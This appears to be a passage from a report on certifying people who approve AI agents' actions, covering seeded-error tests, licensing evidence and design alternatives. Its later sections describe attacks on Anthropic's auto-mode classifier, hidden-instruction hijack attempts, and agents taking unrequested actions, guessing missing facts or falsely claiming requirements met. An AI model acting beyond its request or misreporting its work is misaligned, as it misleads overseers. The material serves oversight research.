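The missing backup may be the hardest to spot, because nothing on the screen is wrong. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and asked several AI systems to find them. All the systems missed the same seven errors, each of which Litvak had created by removing information. People probably find omissions hard to spot too, for the same reason.

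Verí recommends similar questions, in which one fact changes while the agent is working and the candidate must decide what to do. It is much easier to coach candidates for vocabulary questions.

The 180 harmless requests measure false alarms. Approving everything would earn a total score of 90%, so the test needs a minimum number of errors caught and a separate maximum for false alarms, perhaps 18 of the 180. Verí proposes separate requirements like these so that a high score for knowledge can't make up for giving an agent access it shouldn't have. But it notes that nobody has yet tested whether they select people better than a total score does.

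### When nobody agrees on the right answer

The examiner can mark the deletion test because they know what the user asked for and which rows the command would remove. Decisions in other jobs are harder to mark. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out that fairness has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once, so examiners may disagree about whether a recruiter should have overruled an agent's ranking. Even in the tutoring experiment, two senior tutors disagreed about some of the praise, and another expert had to settle the answers.

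The EU's AI Act requires competence in many of the jobs where it is hardest to test. Its duty to appoint competent overseers covers the recruiter, for example, but usually not the person deleting records.

Langer and colleagues describe two ways of checking whether a company's human oversight meets the law. An auditor could go through a checklist, asking whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. A checklist is cheap, but an approver who never catches anything could pass. Alternatively, researchers could watch overseers at work and count the errors they catch. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes specialists and money, and the results from one workplace may not hold in another.

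They suggest combining the two, with real testing where a checklist leaves doubt. For approvers, I would start with the seeded errors, because a checklist gives a clear answer even when the oversight is bad. Companies could share the cost by building a shared pool of requests for common jobs, such as database administration, and adding a few of their own. An international standard might help organise this. ISO/IEC 42105, which gives guidance on human oversight of AI, had reached its final draft by August 2026, according to Verí.

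### What 15 out of 20 means

Luck plays a large part in a short test. If a candidate catches each seeded error with probability *p*, and the errors are equally hard and independent, the chance of catching at least 15 out of 20 is:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k} p^k (1-p)^{20-k}$$

The table compares this with a test five times as long that has the same 75% pass mark:

| Candidate's true hit rate | Chance of catching 15 of 20 | Chance of catching 75 of 100 |
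|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 42% | 16% |
| 80% | 80% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% | Almost 100% |

On a test with 20 errors, one in five candidates who truly catch 80% of errors would fail, and about one in eight who catch only 60% would pass. Resits make it more likely that weaker candidates pass. A candidate who catches 60% and can take three different versions of the test has a 33% chance of passing at least one.

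Real errors also vary in difficulty. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers fixed 75% of the hidden mistakes in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, and the researchers had not expected this gap from their pilot. An examiner who wrote two versions of a test without trying them out could easily make one much harder than the other. Whether a candidate passed could then depend on which version they got.

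A longer test would fix most of this, but people don't behave in a test as they do at work. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which machine-learning researchers had an hour to review a paper containing 36 planted errors. Anyone in that position knows to keep looking, unlike an approver who hasn't seen a harmful request in months.

### Seeded errors at airport security

Airports have long tested their baggage screeners during ordinary shifts. While a screener checks real bags, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to some of the X-rays. It records whether the screener reports the item and then reveals whether it was planted. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years at a European airport, where the software added them to about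 2.9% of bags.

The screeners' scores on planted errors predicted how well they caught real prohibited items that people tried to carry through security in nearly 1,200 undercover tests. This link to real detection is better evidence than any AI literacy test can offer.

But a useful score takes many planted images. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill and not luck. It took about 100 images per screener to reach 0.7, which they consider enough for a first impression. If the score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Their data followed a standard formula for what happens to a reliability of $r_1$ when a test becomes $k$ times as long:

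$$r_2 = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

By this formula, a test needs about 170 planted images to reach a reliability of 0.8 and nearly 390 to reach 0.9. With only 20, its reliability would be about 0.3. The figures could be better or worse for approvers, since they depend on how much people differ in skill, but 20 seeded errors would be a weak basis for taking away someone's job.

Waiting for real errors to reach these numbers would take far too long. If an approver sees 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, 100 harmful requests will take about four years to arrive, and the employer may never hear about some of those the approver missed. If the employer planted errors in 2% of requests, the approver would see 100 in ten weeks and 390 in about nine months.

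Testing approvers with seeded errors works only for those who review many actions. Someone who reviews three deletions a day would see a seeded error about once every 17 working days and would need more than six years to see 100. These approvers may well handle the most dangerous actions, so they would have to be tested in a simulator.

The airport's method also records only hits. Buser and colleagues note that showing screeners complete images of harmless bags would measure false alarms too. To check for false alarms among approvers, a senior colleague could review a sample of the requests they refused.

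Frequent seeding may also keep approvers alert, since people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this is weak evidence at most. If alertness does fade that fast, one seeded error a month would do little to keep approvers alert.

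Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such testing is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well instead of doing the job well. An approver who learned to recognise the planted requests could score perfectly and still miss real errors. This is plausible, because screeners at one airport thought that about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic.

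### Why a pass may not last

A test of what approvers know about AI can go out of date as AI changes. Bogart and colleagues first used an AI literacy test published in 2023, which treated people as better than AI at proving mathematical theorems. A candidate who knows how much AI has improved since then would now be marked wrong on that question. Tests built around a particular agent's mistakes could go out of date even faster, because a new model may make different ones.

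Candidates also get better at the test itself. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* saw their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden mistakes they fixed rose from 27.8% in the first half to 51.4% in the second. Some of this improvement was probably real learning, since their checks became better targeted. But one participant said the results had made him suspect "a trap in the questions", and approvers get no such warning in ordinary work. Examiners would need to replace their questions regularly, as the airport did with at least 10% of its images each year.

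Skills may fade too, especially when a machine does the work that used to maintain them. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of the "ironies of automation", because people still have to deal with the automation's failures but no longer do the routine work that kept them good enough to do so. A programmer who scores well today may score worse after two years of approving an agent's code instead of writing any.

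The recent evidence for this is suggestive but thin. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." Mitchell and colleagues cite reports of weaker critical thinking and vigilance in people who use AI for long periods. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, though the writers may only have been making less effort at the time. An employer couldn't use any of this to estimate how quickly an approver's hit rate would fall.

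Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. That seems sensible for a database administrator, who could write and run a few deletions by hand each month on a test copy. The exercise is harder for people who started the work after agents arrived, because they may never have learned the skill it is meant to preserve.

A qualification for approvers should therefore expire, but it is hard to say when. Langer and colleagues leave open whether companies should test their oversight again after each software update or change of staff. After an update, a short test on the new model's known failures would be more practical than a full examination. Approvers could also take a longer test every year or so, in case their own skills have declined.

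### One examination or continuous checks

An examination can test approvers before their first live request, which is a large advantage over checks at work. It can also include disasters that an employer would hesitate to stage during a normal working day, and it can hold people from different companies to the same standard. It may also help employers choose whom to train. CASRA (2020), a Swiss security research centre, reports that screeners hired using an object-recognition test did better at work than screeners hired without it. The ability this test measures varies a lot between people and is probably fairly stable, so a course might not have closed the gap.

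Continuous checks show what approvers do when they are tired, busy and expecting nothing unusual, which an examination can't show. The employer can also keep the checks current by seeding new kinds of error as soon as the model changes. But because the employer runs the checks, it can make the errors easier to spot or stop checking if it dislikes the results. Approvers also can't use their scores to prove their skill to another company, which has no way of knowing how hard the errors were to spot.

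EU rules for airport screeners combine the two. Screeners must qualify before they start, and they must take more training if their score on planted images falls below a threshold. An employer could certify approvers separately for each type of request, as Waymo does, and suspend a certification if the approver later missed too many seeded errors of that type. The threshold would have to allow for luck, because an approver who catches 80% of errors on average will still miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time.

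## What would compulsory certification cost, and when is it only a credential?

Putting 1,000 approvers through a 20-hour course would cost about €1 million in working time alone. Whether the course pays for itself depends mostly on how many harmful requests the approvers see and how many more of those requests they stop after training. Compulsory qualifications have had mixed results in other occupations. Licensing American midwives in the early twentieth century, often after only basic instruction, reduced deaths in childbirth. A compulsory fifth year of study for accountants kept people out of the profession and had no detectable effect on the quality of those who joined.

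### A break-even calculation

Suppose 1,000 approvers must take a 20-hour course, and an hour of their time costs €50. The course then costs 1,000 × 20 × €50, or €1 million. Each approver handles 10,000 requests a year, about 45 per working day, and 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. Together they receive 10 million requests a year, of which 1,000 are harmful. If the course raises the share of harmful requests they catch by 10 percentage points, they stop 100 more harmful actions a year. If each of those actions would have cost €10,000, that saves €1 million, so the course breaks even in the first year.

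The number of approvers makes no difference to whether the course breaks even. For each approver, the yearly saving is

$$\text{requests} \times \text{harm rate} \times \text{gain in hit rate} \times \text{loss per harmful action}$$

Here that is 10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.10 × €10,000, or €1,000, which matches the cost of 20 hours at €50. All of these numbers are invented, and small changes in them can turn a bargain into a waste. The table shows the first-year result for all 1,000 approvers:

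| Share of requests that are harmful | No gain in hit rate | Gain of 2 points | Gain of 10 points | Gain of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | −€1 million | +€1 million | +€9 million | +€19 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | −€1 million | −€0.8 million | Break-even | +€1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | −€1 million | −€0.98 million | −€0.9 million | −€0.8 million |

If the course doesn't raise the hit rate, it loses the full million, no matter how dangerous the requests are. Existing experiments on training don't rule out the possibility that a course would fail to raise approvers' hit rate.

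The number of requests matters as much as the harm rate. Under the original assumptions, training someone who approves 100 requests a year would save only €10, so the course would not be worth their time unless each harmful action cost about €1 million. That is possible for someone who approves changes to a bank's live systems, but not for someone whose agent organizes a shared calendar.

The calculation also leaves out the course's effect on harmless requests. If trained approvers become warier and their false-alarm rate rises by one point, they will refuse about 100,000 more harmless actions a year. At five minutes per refusal, that costs about €420,000. If they also spend five seconds longer on every request, that adds nearly €700,000. With both costs included, the hit rate would have to rise by about 21 points for the course to break even in its first year.

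A course looks more cost-effective if its benefits last several years, because the employer pays only once. But the employer may have to pay for it again whenever the agent gets a new model.

### Fees, delays and false confidence

Certification takes money as well as time. One example is the AI governance exam run by IAPP, a professional association that began in the field of privacy. IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024) lists a fee of $649 for members and $799 for everyone else, with retakes at $475 and $625. The exam fee was the same in 2026, according to *What Is AIGP?* by Training Camp, a company that sells preparation courses. Training Camp's *AIGP Certification* lists IAPP's own online course at $995 for members and $1,195 for others.

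For 1,000 non-members, the exam and course would cost nearly $2 million. IAPP also recommends at least 30 hours of study, which would add €1.5 million in working time at €50 an hour. A multiple-choice exam for approvers could be much cheaper if a government ran it at cost. An exam with a working agent and a copy of a database would cost more to build but would be a much better test.

Certification also causes delays. A new database administrator who waits three weeks for an exam can't approve anything in the meantime, so colleagues take on about 45 more requests a day. A small company with only one certified approver would have to stop its agents whenever that person was ill.

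The cost of false confidence is harder to estimate. A manager who knows that every approver is certified may drop a second check or put off fixing a confusing screen. If the course achieves nothing and the company drops a safeguard that used to stop 50 harmful actions a year, the first-year loss is €1.5 million instead of €1 million.

### Fewer approvers and higher pay

Some people won't be able to get a compulsory certificate, or won't think it worth the trouble, and those who have one can ask for more money. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) uses a large government survey of workers to estimate the size of these effects when a state goes from licensing nobody in an occupation to licensing everybody. It compares occupations that some states license and others don't, such as dental assisting, which Minnesota licenses and Wisconsin doesn't.

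Wages rose by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, while employment fell by 29%. The wage estimate barely changed in robustness checks. Adding further controls, or comparing only similar occupations or neighbouring states, reduced the estimated fall in employment to between 8% and 27%, so 29% may be too high.

A full-time approver who works 1,700 hours a year at €50 an hour costs the employer €85,000. A 15% rise would add €12,750 a year, almost 13 times the cost of the course. A short certificate should raise pay much less, because these licences are far more demanding. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that their average burden is equivalent to about 1.36 years of a worker's time. The extra pay goes to the approver, so it isn't a loss to society as a whole, but it is a loss to the employer, and each increase gives the employer another reason to let the agent run without approval.

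Licensing reduced employment most, by 51%, among the groups of workers who change occupation most often, and hardly changed it among those who change least. Approving AI actions is often a small part of another job, so many occasional approvers might stop doing it if they had to be certified. If 300 of the 1,000 approvers dropped out, the other 700 would each have about 65 requests a day instead of 45. The extra load could worsen approval fatigue and cancel some of the benefit of the course.

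Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing reduces the value workers and customers get from an occupation by about 12%. Workers bear about 70% of the loss, because their higher wages offset only about 60% of the licence's cost to them. Customers seem to value licensed workers more, but this offsets only 80% of the price increase. The loss to customers is uncertain and could be zero.

The 12% does not apply directly to approvers. The calculation assumes that licensing affects only the worker and the customer, and Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge that this leaves out people such as passers-by at a building site. Harm to outsiders is one of the main reasons for certifying approvers. Kleiner and Soltas also found that customers value licensing more in occupations that more states license. When they extend that pattern to occupations that no state licenses, they get an average benefit of zero. Approvers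 are in that group only because the job is so new, not because lawmakers considered a licence and decided against it.

### When a requirement raised quality

Midwife licensing is the most encouraging example. In 1900 only eight American states required midwives to hold a licence. Between then and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen towns and cities introduced this requirement. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compares the change in mothers' deaths after each state's law with the change over the same years in states whose rules stayed the same.

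Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%. The average was about 650 deaths per 100,000 births, so a 7% reduction means about 45 fewer. Midwives attended only about 40% of births before the First World War, so the reduction among their patients may have been around 18%. General progress in hygiene doesn't seem to explain the decline, because deaths from tetanus and from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth didn't fall when the laws came in.

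Even the lightest requirements cut deaths by about 5%. In the eight states that had them, a midwife could get a licence after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Requiring an exam had no detectable extra effect. Requiring graduation from a midwifery school may have saved more lives, but that difference could be due to chance. Anderson and colleagues also found no fall in the number of midwives, although the census probably missed many untrained women who attended births occasionally.

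The lessons addressed a major cause of maternal death. Childbed fever, an infection that attendants often carried to the mother, caused 38% of maternal deaths in these years, and instructors taught midwives to keep clean, interfere as little as possible and call a doctor when something went wrong. An equally simple rule for approvers might be to open the backup before allowing a permanent deletion. Nobody knows whether skipping checks like this causes as large a share of the harm from AI agents as poor hygiene did of maternal deaths. The states also introduced the lessons and the licence together, so the study can't show whether voluntary lessons would have saved as many lives.

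For American investment advisers, the content of a qualifying exam affected later misconduct. Until 2010, one of their exams gave 80% of its weight to rules and ethics, such as which kinds of payment an adviser may accept. The examiners then cut this share to 50% and gave more weight to technical subjects such as financial ratios. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had taken different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the older version were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.

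The study covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and financial representatives from 2007 to 2017, according to MIT Sloan's *Can ethics be taught?* (2019). The examiners reallocated questions without adding any, so the more effective exam probably cost candidates about the same. But the comparison included only people who had passed one version or the other, so it doesn't show what would happen without an exam. People who took the exam before and after 2010 may also differ in ways their employment records don't show.

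Misconduct mostly comes from temptation, while approvers more often fail through inattention, so we shouldn't expect the same 25% effect from an ethics exam for approvers. But the exam made less difference at firms where misconduct was common, and that pattern probably carries over. A certificate would presumably help least at companies that push approvers to say yes.

### When a requirement mostly kept people out

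The accountants' rule cost much more and had less evidence of benefit. Americans must be licensed as certified public accountants to audit a public company's accounts. Besides passing a national exam, candidates used to need 120 credit hours of college study, or about four years. Florida raised the study requirement to 150 hours in 1983, and every other state eventually followed. Supporters said the extra year would attract better candidates and improve audits.

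Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, used the different starting dates to measure the rule's effect. The number of people taking the exam for the first time fell by 15%. The rule seems to have deterred strong candidates as well as weak ones, since fewer people passed all four parts of the exam at one sitting, perhaps because able students had better uses for another year.

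Barrios then followed the careers of more than 23,000 accountants using their online résumés. Those who had studied under the rule didn't get promoted faster, stay longer with their employers or write better job descriptions. These are indirect measures, and people choose what to put in a résumé, so the rule may have had benefits that Barrios couldn't see. But accountants with master's degrees did get promoted faster in the same data, so the method can detect some differences.

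The most likely reason for the poor result is that the extra hours didn't have to be in accounting. Candidates could meet the rule with a second major or unrelated courses. Sutherland (2023) found in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets* that the fall in entry was 13% greater among minority candidates, apparently because their families were less able to pay for a fifth year. At least half the states are now creating routes that let experience replace some of the credits, according to Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants?*.

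Stricter rules for dentists had a similar result. Anderson and colleagues describe a study of US Air Force recruits in which those who grew up in the states with the strictest licensing had no better teeth than the others, although basic dental care seemed to cost more in those states.

Most of the midwives had no formal training before, and what they learned prevented deaths they were likely to cause. Future accountants already needed about four years of college and a pass on a national exam, and the rule added a year of almost any courses they liked. Approvers resemble the midwives in starting with no common standard, but they could end up like the accountants if the law accepted any course with "AI" in its title.

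### The certificates on sale today

There are plenty of such courses. IAPP offers an exam for its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) qualification. The training company Tonex offers several certificates, including one for overseers, described in *Certified Human-AI Oversight Professional (CHAIOP)*. The chip company NVIDIA certifies people who work on agents, and Certiprof certifies "AI agent managers". PECB, another certification company, published its *Certified Artificial Intelligence Manager Candidate Handbook* (2026) for a similar market.

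| Seller | Who it is for | What it covers or examines |
|---|---|---|
| IAPP (AIGP) | People who govern AI in an organisation, such as project managers and data scientists | 85 scored questions in an exam of 2 hours 45 minutes |
| Tonex (oversight professional) | Anyone; no prerequisites | Principles of oversight, the overseer's role and ways of working with AI |
| Tonex (human-in-the-loop specialist) | People who put humans into AI processes | A two-day course with quizzes and a project; 70% to pass an exam of multiple-choice and scenario questions |
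| NVIDIA (agentic AI) | People who build and run agents | Human oversight is 5% of the exam, and concerns how to design it |
| Certiprof (agent manager) | Managers | Governance, monitoring, risk, redesigning work and measuring business results |

Some of this is useful, and a governance course could help a company decide which actions should need approval. But someone who knows the EU AI Act thoroughly could still approve a command that deletes the wrong table. None of these descriptions mentions giving candidates a series of real approval requests and counting how many harmful ones they stop.

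None of the sellers appears to have published evidence that its certificate predicts how well people catch an agent's mistakes. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promotes one of its AI certificates with a survey finding that workers with AI credentials are promoted 3.5 times faster than their peers. Barrios also measured promotions, but compared accountants whom the law had treated differently. The workers in the survey chose to earn a credential, so they may have been more ambitious. Their employers may also have promoted them because of the credential, whether or not they worked better.

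An official listing doesn't settle whether a course offers more than a credential. Tonex's oversight course appears in a training catalogue run by the US government's cybersecurity agency, but the agency doesn't own the course, according to the catalogue. Expiry dates can mislead too. IAPP's certificate lasts two years, and renewing it requires 20 credits of further education and, for non-members, a $250 fee, according to IAPP's *AIGP Exam*. Holders don't have to retake the exam, so renewal is evidence that they have kept studying, but not that they can still do what the exam tested.

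Making one of these certificates compulsory for approvers today would therefore be credentialism. A seller could test fairly cheaply whether people who earn its certificate become better at reviewing requests. It could give the same set of requests with seeded errors to people who had just passed its exam and to people who had signed up but not yet started, then publish both groups' hit rates and false-alarm rates. If the certificate holders did no better, lawmakers would know not to require the certificate.

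### Who gains from a licence

People who already hold a licence benefit when it becomes harder to get, so they have a reason to support requirements that do nothing for quality. The history of accounting fits this well. In 1988, 84% of the members who voted in a ballot of the accountants' professional body backed the 150-hour requirement. It applied only to new members from 2000, so the voters didn't have to meet it themselves. Universities had an interest too. Barrios describes how four-year colleges in Oklahoma lobbied against a bill that required graduate courses, which they couldn't offer. The bill passed after its supporters changed it to accept undergraduate courses.

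Doctors campaigned for the midwives' licence, and some of them wanted to abolish midwives. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, although studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors died more often than those attended by trained midwives. The licence still saved lives. A group with a stake in a rule can support a good one, so lawmakers need to look at evidence about the rule as well as question its supporters' motives.

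Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) argues against licences for AI companies. The writer is a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, which manages more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. In his experience, these licences shut out competitors, discouraged innovation and made their holders rich and politically powerful. He would prefer standards for the effects of AI that apply to everyone.

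The comparison with approvers is loose, because radio frequencies are limited, while a government could certify every approver who passed. Some companies could still profit from a badly written rule. If only the maker of an agent could certify the people who approve its actions, a customer would have to retrain all its approvers before switching to a rival's agent. Large companies could also afford to run their own courses, while smaller competitors would have to buy them from someone else.

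Supporters of certification can reply that lawmakers can write the rule to prevent most of this:

- A narrow rule would cover only people who approve particular high-consequence actions, so most users of AI agents would never need a certificate.
- An open examination would let anyone take the test without first buying a course, and the organisation that marks it would not sell courses.
- With no degree requirement, the main cost would be the time needed to learn the task, and a skilled technician without a degree could qualify as easily as a graduate.

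An open examination would also save money. If 400 of the 1,000 approvers could pass without the 20-hour course, their employers would save €400,000 in working time. Under the accountants' rule, by contrast, even someone who could easily pass the exam had to earn the extra credits.

These limits reduce the incentive to shut people out, but they don't guarantee that the exam measures anything useful. They can also conflict. If lawmakers make certificates too narrow, an approver who handles deletions, payments and access requests may need three, each with its own fee. Charging one fee and giving a separate short test for each type of action would avoid this.

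Lawmakers often exempt people who already do the job from a new certification rule, as some states did for practising midwives. Exempting existing approvers would avoid a rush for exam places and make the rule more popular with them. But it would protect them from new competitors while leaving their skill untested. Giving them a year's notice and a free first attempt at the exam would be fairer, and the results would show how good they were before they had to take a course.

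## Would changing the system work better than qualifying the person?

Changing the system can prevent a good deal of harm without making anyone better at approving. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with no special training stopped many more harmful requests when the approval message gave them more information. But most such changes still leave some decisions, usually the difficult ones, to a person.

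### Automated review

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made its classifier, called "auto mode", the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation now lists auto mode as the default for interactive coding sessions on every plan. One exception is organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, whose sessions still start with manual approval.

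The classifier receives the user's messages and the commands the agent proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. A human approver who reads a claim such as "I have already backed this up" can be misled by it. If the classifier blocks a command, the agent tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval.

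The classifier stopped dangerous commands far more often than the 1,053 testers did. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked it with artificial cases, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another test that Anthropic commissioned provides little evidence of what the classifier adds, because the models already resisted nearly every attack. None of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no classifier.

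The engineers also withhold the results of earlier commands from the classifier. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a particular job number, the classifier therefore can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. In Grigorev's case, it would have received the command that unpacked the old archive, but not the change this made to Terraform's record. Grigorev had also agreed to the deletion, so the classifier might well have allowed it.

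Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and still advises people to review sensitive operations. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks every command by hand when the agent touches live infrastructure. Anthropic chose which customers to feature, so this example doesn't show what most users do. The engineer's approach is still a sensible way to divide the work, because people keep the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

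People can still make the wrong decision when an automated reviewer refers an action to them. Yan gave 44 people a reviewer that allowed 8 of the day's 18 actions and referred the other 10 to them. Those 10 included all seven actions that went beyond the user's request, but the users approved them 46% of the time. Excluding one of these seven actions, a call to the airport, the approval rate was still 40%.

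People who had to judge all 18 actions did slightly better than those who judged fewer, though the difference could easily be chance. Reducing the number of requests therefore didn't make people noticeably more careful, at least in a session of about 11 minutes. Telling them why the reviewer had stopped an action might have helped, but Yan's reviewer gave only a verdict.

### Fixed limits on what the agent can do

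An employer can also make some actions impossible. If the agent's database account has no permission to delete rows, a DELETE command fails even if a careless person approves it. Willison prefers such limits to AI-based review, whose decisions are hard to predict. He wants agents to run in a sandbox where fixed rules restrict access to files and network connections.

Some of the companies Vorwerck describes combine the two approaches. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid their agents to run the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, stops auto mode from approving messages to other people.

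Fixed limits don't depend on anyone staying alert, but they block or allow good and bad deletions alike. They also take work to maintain. Anthropic's engineers note that each new capability needs configuring in a sandbox, and that a task requiring network access breaks the isolation. When the limits get in the way too often, people are likely to loosen them.

Someone also has to choose the limits, and ordinary users may not choose well. Yan asked a third group of 35 people to write one rule each for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it. They chose "ask first" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the agent then asked about actions that went beyond the request, they approved 67% of them. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for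 people who had written no rules and judged every action.

The best rule for private information would have been "never", because none of the user's requests required any. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it. People couldn't have known when they wrote the rule that no request would need private information, but someone who knew the work might have guessed.

Hossain and colleagues built a more flexible limit. In their example, a user allows an agent to send summary totals to an auditor, but not the underlying invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a report and asks to send it. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless. Their monitor records where the contents of each file came from, so it can trace the report back to the forbidden rows.

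When the monitor could block actions, one agent did something harmful in 6 of 120 attack runs, down from 52. The agent also completed slightly fewer harmless jobs, 100 of 120 instead of 104. But when the monitor had incomplete records, it blocked whatever it couldn't assess, and the share of harmless jobs completed fell to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what is missing. The approver would then get few requests, all of them cases the software couldn't settle.

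### Approving a plan instead of each step

A company can ask users to make one large decision instead of many small ones. Claude Code, for example, can draw up a plan before it changes anything. The user can then reject the plan, approve it and review each edit, or approve it and switch to auto mode. If they switch to auto mode, the plan may be the only thing they look at before the work is finished.

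People seem to read plans, since Claude Code users reject them far more often than they reject individual requests. Plans are also written in ordinary language, so a user who can't read database commands may still notice an unwanted deletion.

But a person can only approve what is in the plan. A plan for Grigorev's job would have listed removing the duplicate systems, which was what he wanted. The danger arose later, when the agent unpacked the archive. Plans are therefore safer when the agent must also ask again before any irreversible step, or when its circumstances change.

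Mitchell and colleagues suggest another way to group decisions, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. This suits edits to a document or a program, since the reviewer can see how the changes fit together and undo them. For payments and emails, the review would come too late unless the agent only prepared them and waited for approval.

### What the screen shows

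Hossain and colleagues compared four versions of the approval screen, with 20 volunteers using each:

| What the screen showed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
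| The same facts, with the likely consequence stated and linked to evidence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with so few people, that extra improvement could be chance. It didn't help with harmful requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 out of 30 of those whether they saw the log or the stated consequence.

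The most detailed screens took about twice as long to use as the simplest. An approver with 100 requests a day would spend an extra 28 minutes on the version that states the consequence. That is reasonable for someone hired to oversee agents, but an ordinary user would probably start skimming. A company could avoid this by showing the detailed screen only for high-consequence actions.

Better presentation doesn't always help people catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies run at Microsoft with a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

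The first study tested the agent's existing display, a long record of its steps with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

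The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is rough because each kind of summary came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Someone approving a plan could easily make the same mistake.

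For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record and linked the two. Each participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

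The four-point difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display made people quicker, and more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit, and the increase in confidence is uncertain too. Participants could also redo the task in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

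One likely reason for the false confidence is that the researchers based the checklist on the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Hossain and colleagues took their facts from a recorder that doesn't rely on the agent's account. That seems much safer, but the statements on their screen were always correct. They note that researchers still need to test whether people would catch a wrong one.

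### Questions before the click

Software can also make the approver stop and think. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that it ask the approver "what assumption does this approval rest on?" before a high-stakes action, or have people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.

Evidence that such prompts work is limited. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the 2026 trial of on-screen prompts, can't show whether a prompt could replace training, because all 72 doctors already had AI training. In the flight simulator, the word "Verify" made no detectable difference. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their over-reliance, which gives a software company a reason to leave the questions out.

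Asking the approver a question whose answer the software can check seems more promising. Before showing how many rows a command will delete, the software could ask how many the approver expects. If the approver types 200 and the command matches 40,000, the software can hold the deletion until someone explains the difference. An approver couldn't get past this question by reflex, although one who knew nothing about the database could only guess.

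### Breaks, second reviewers and divided roles

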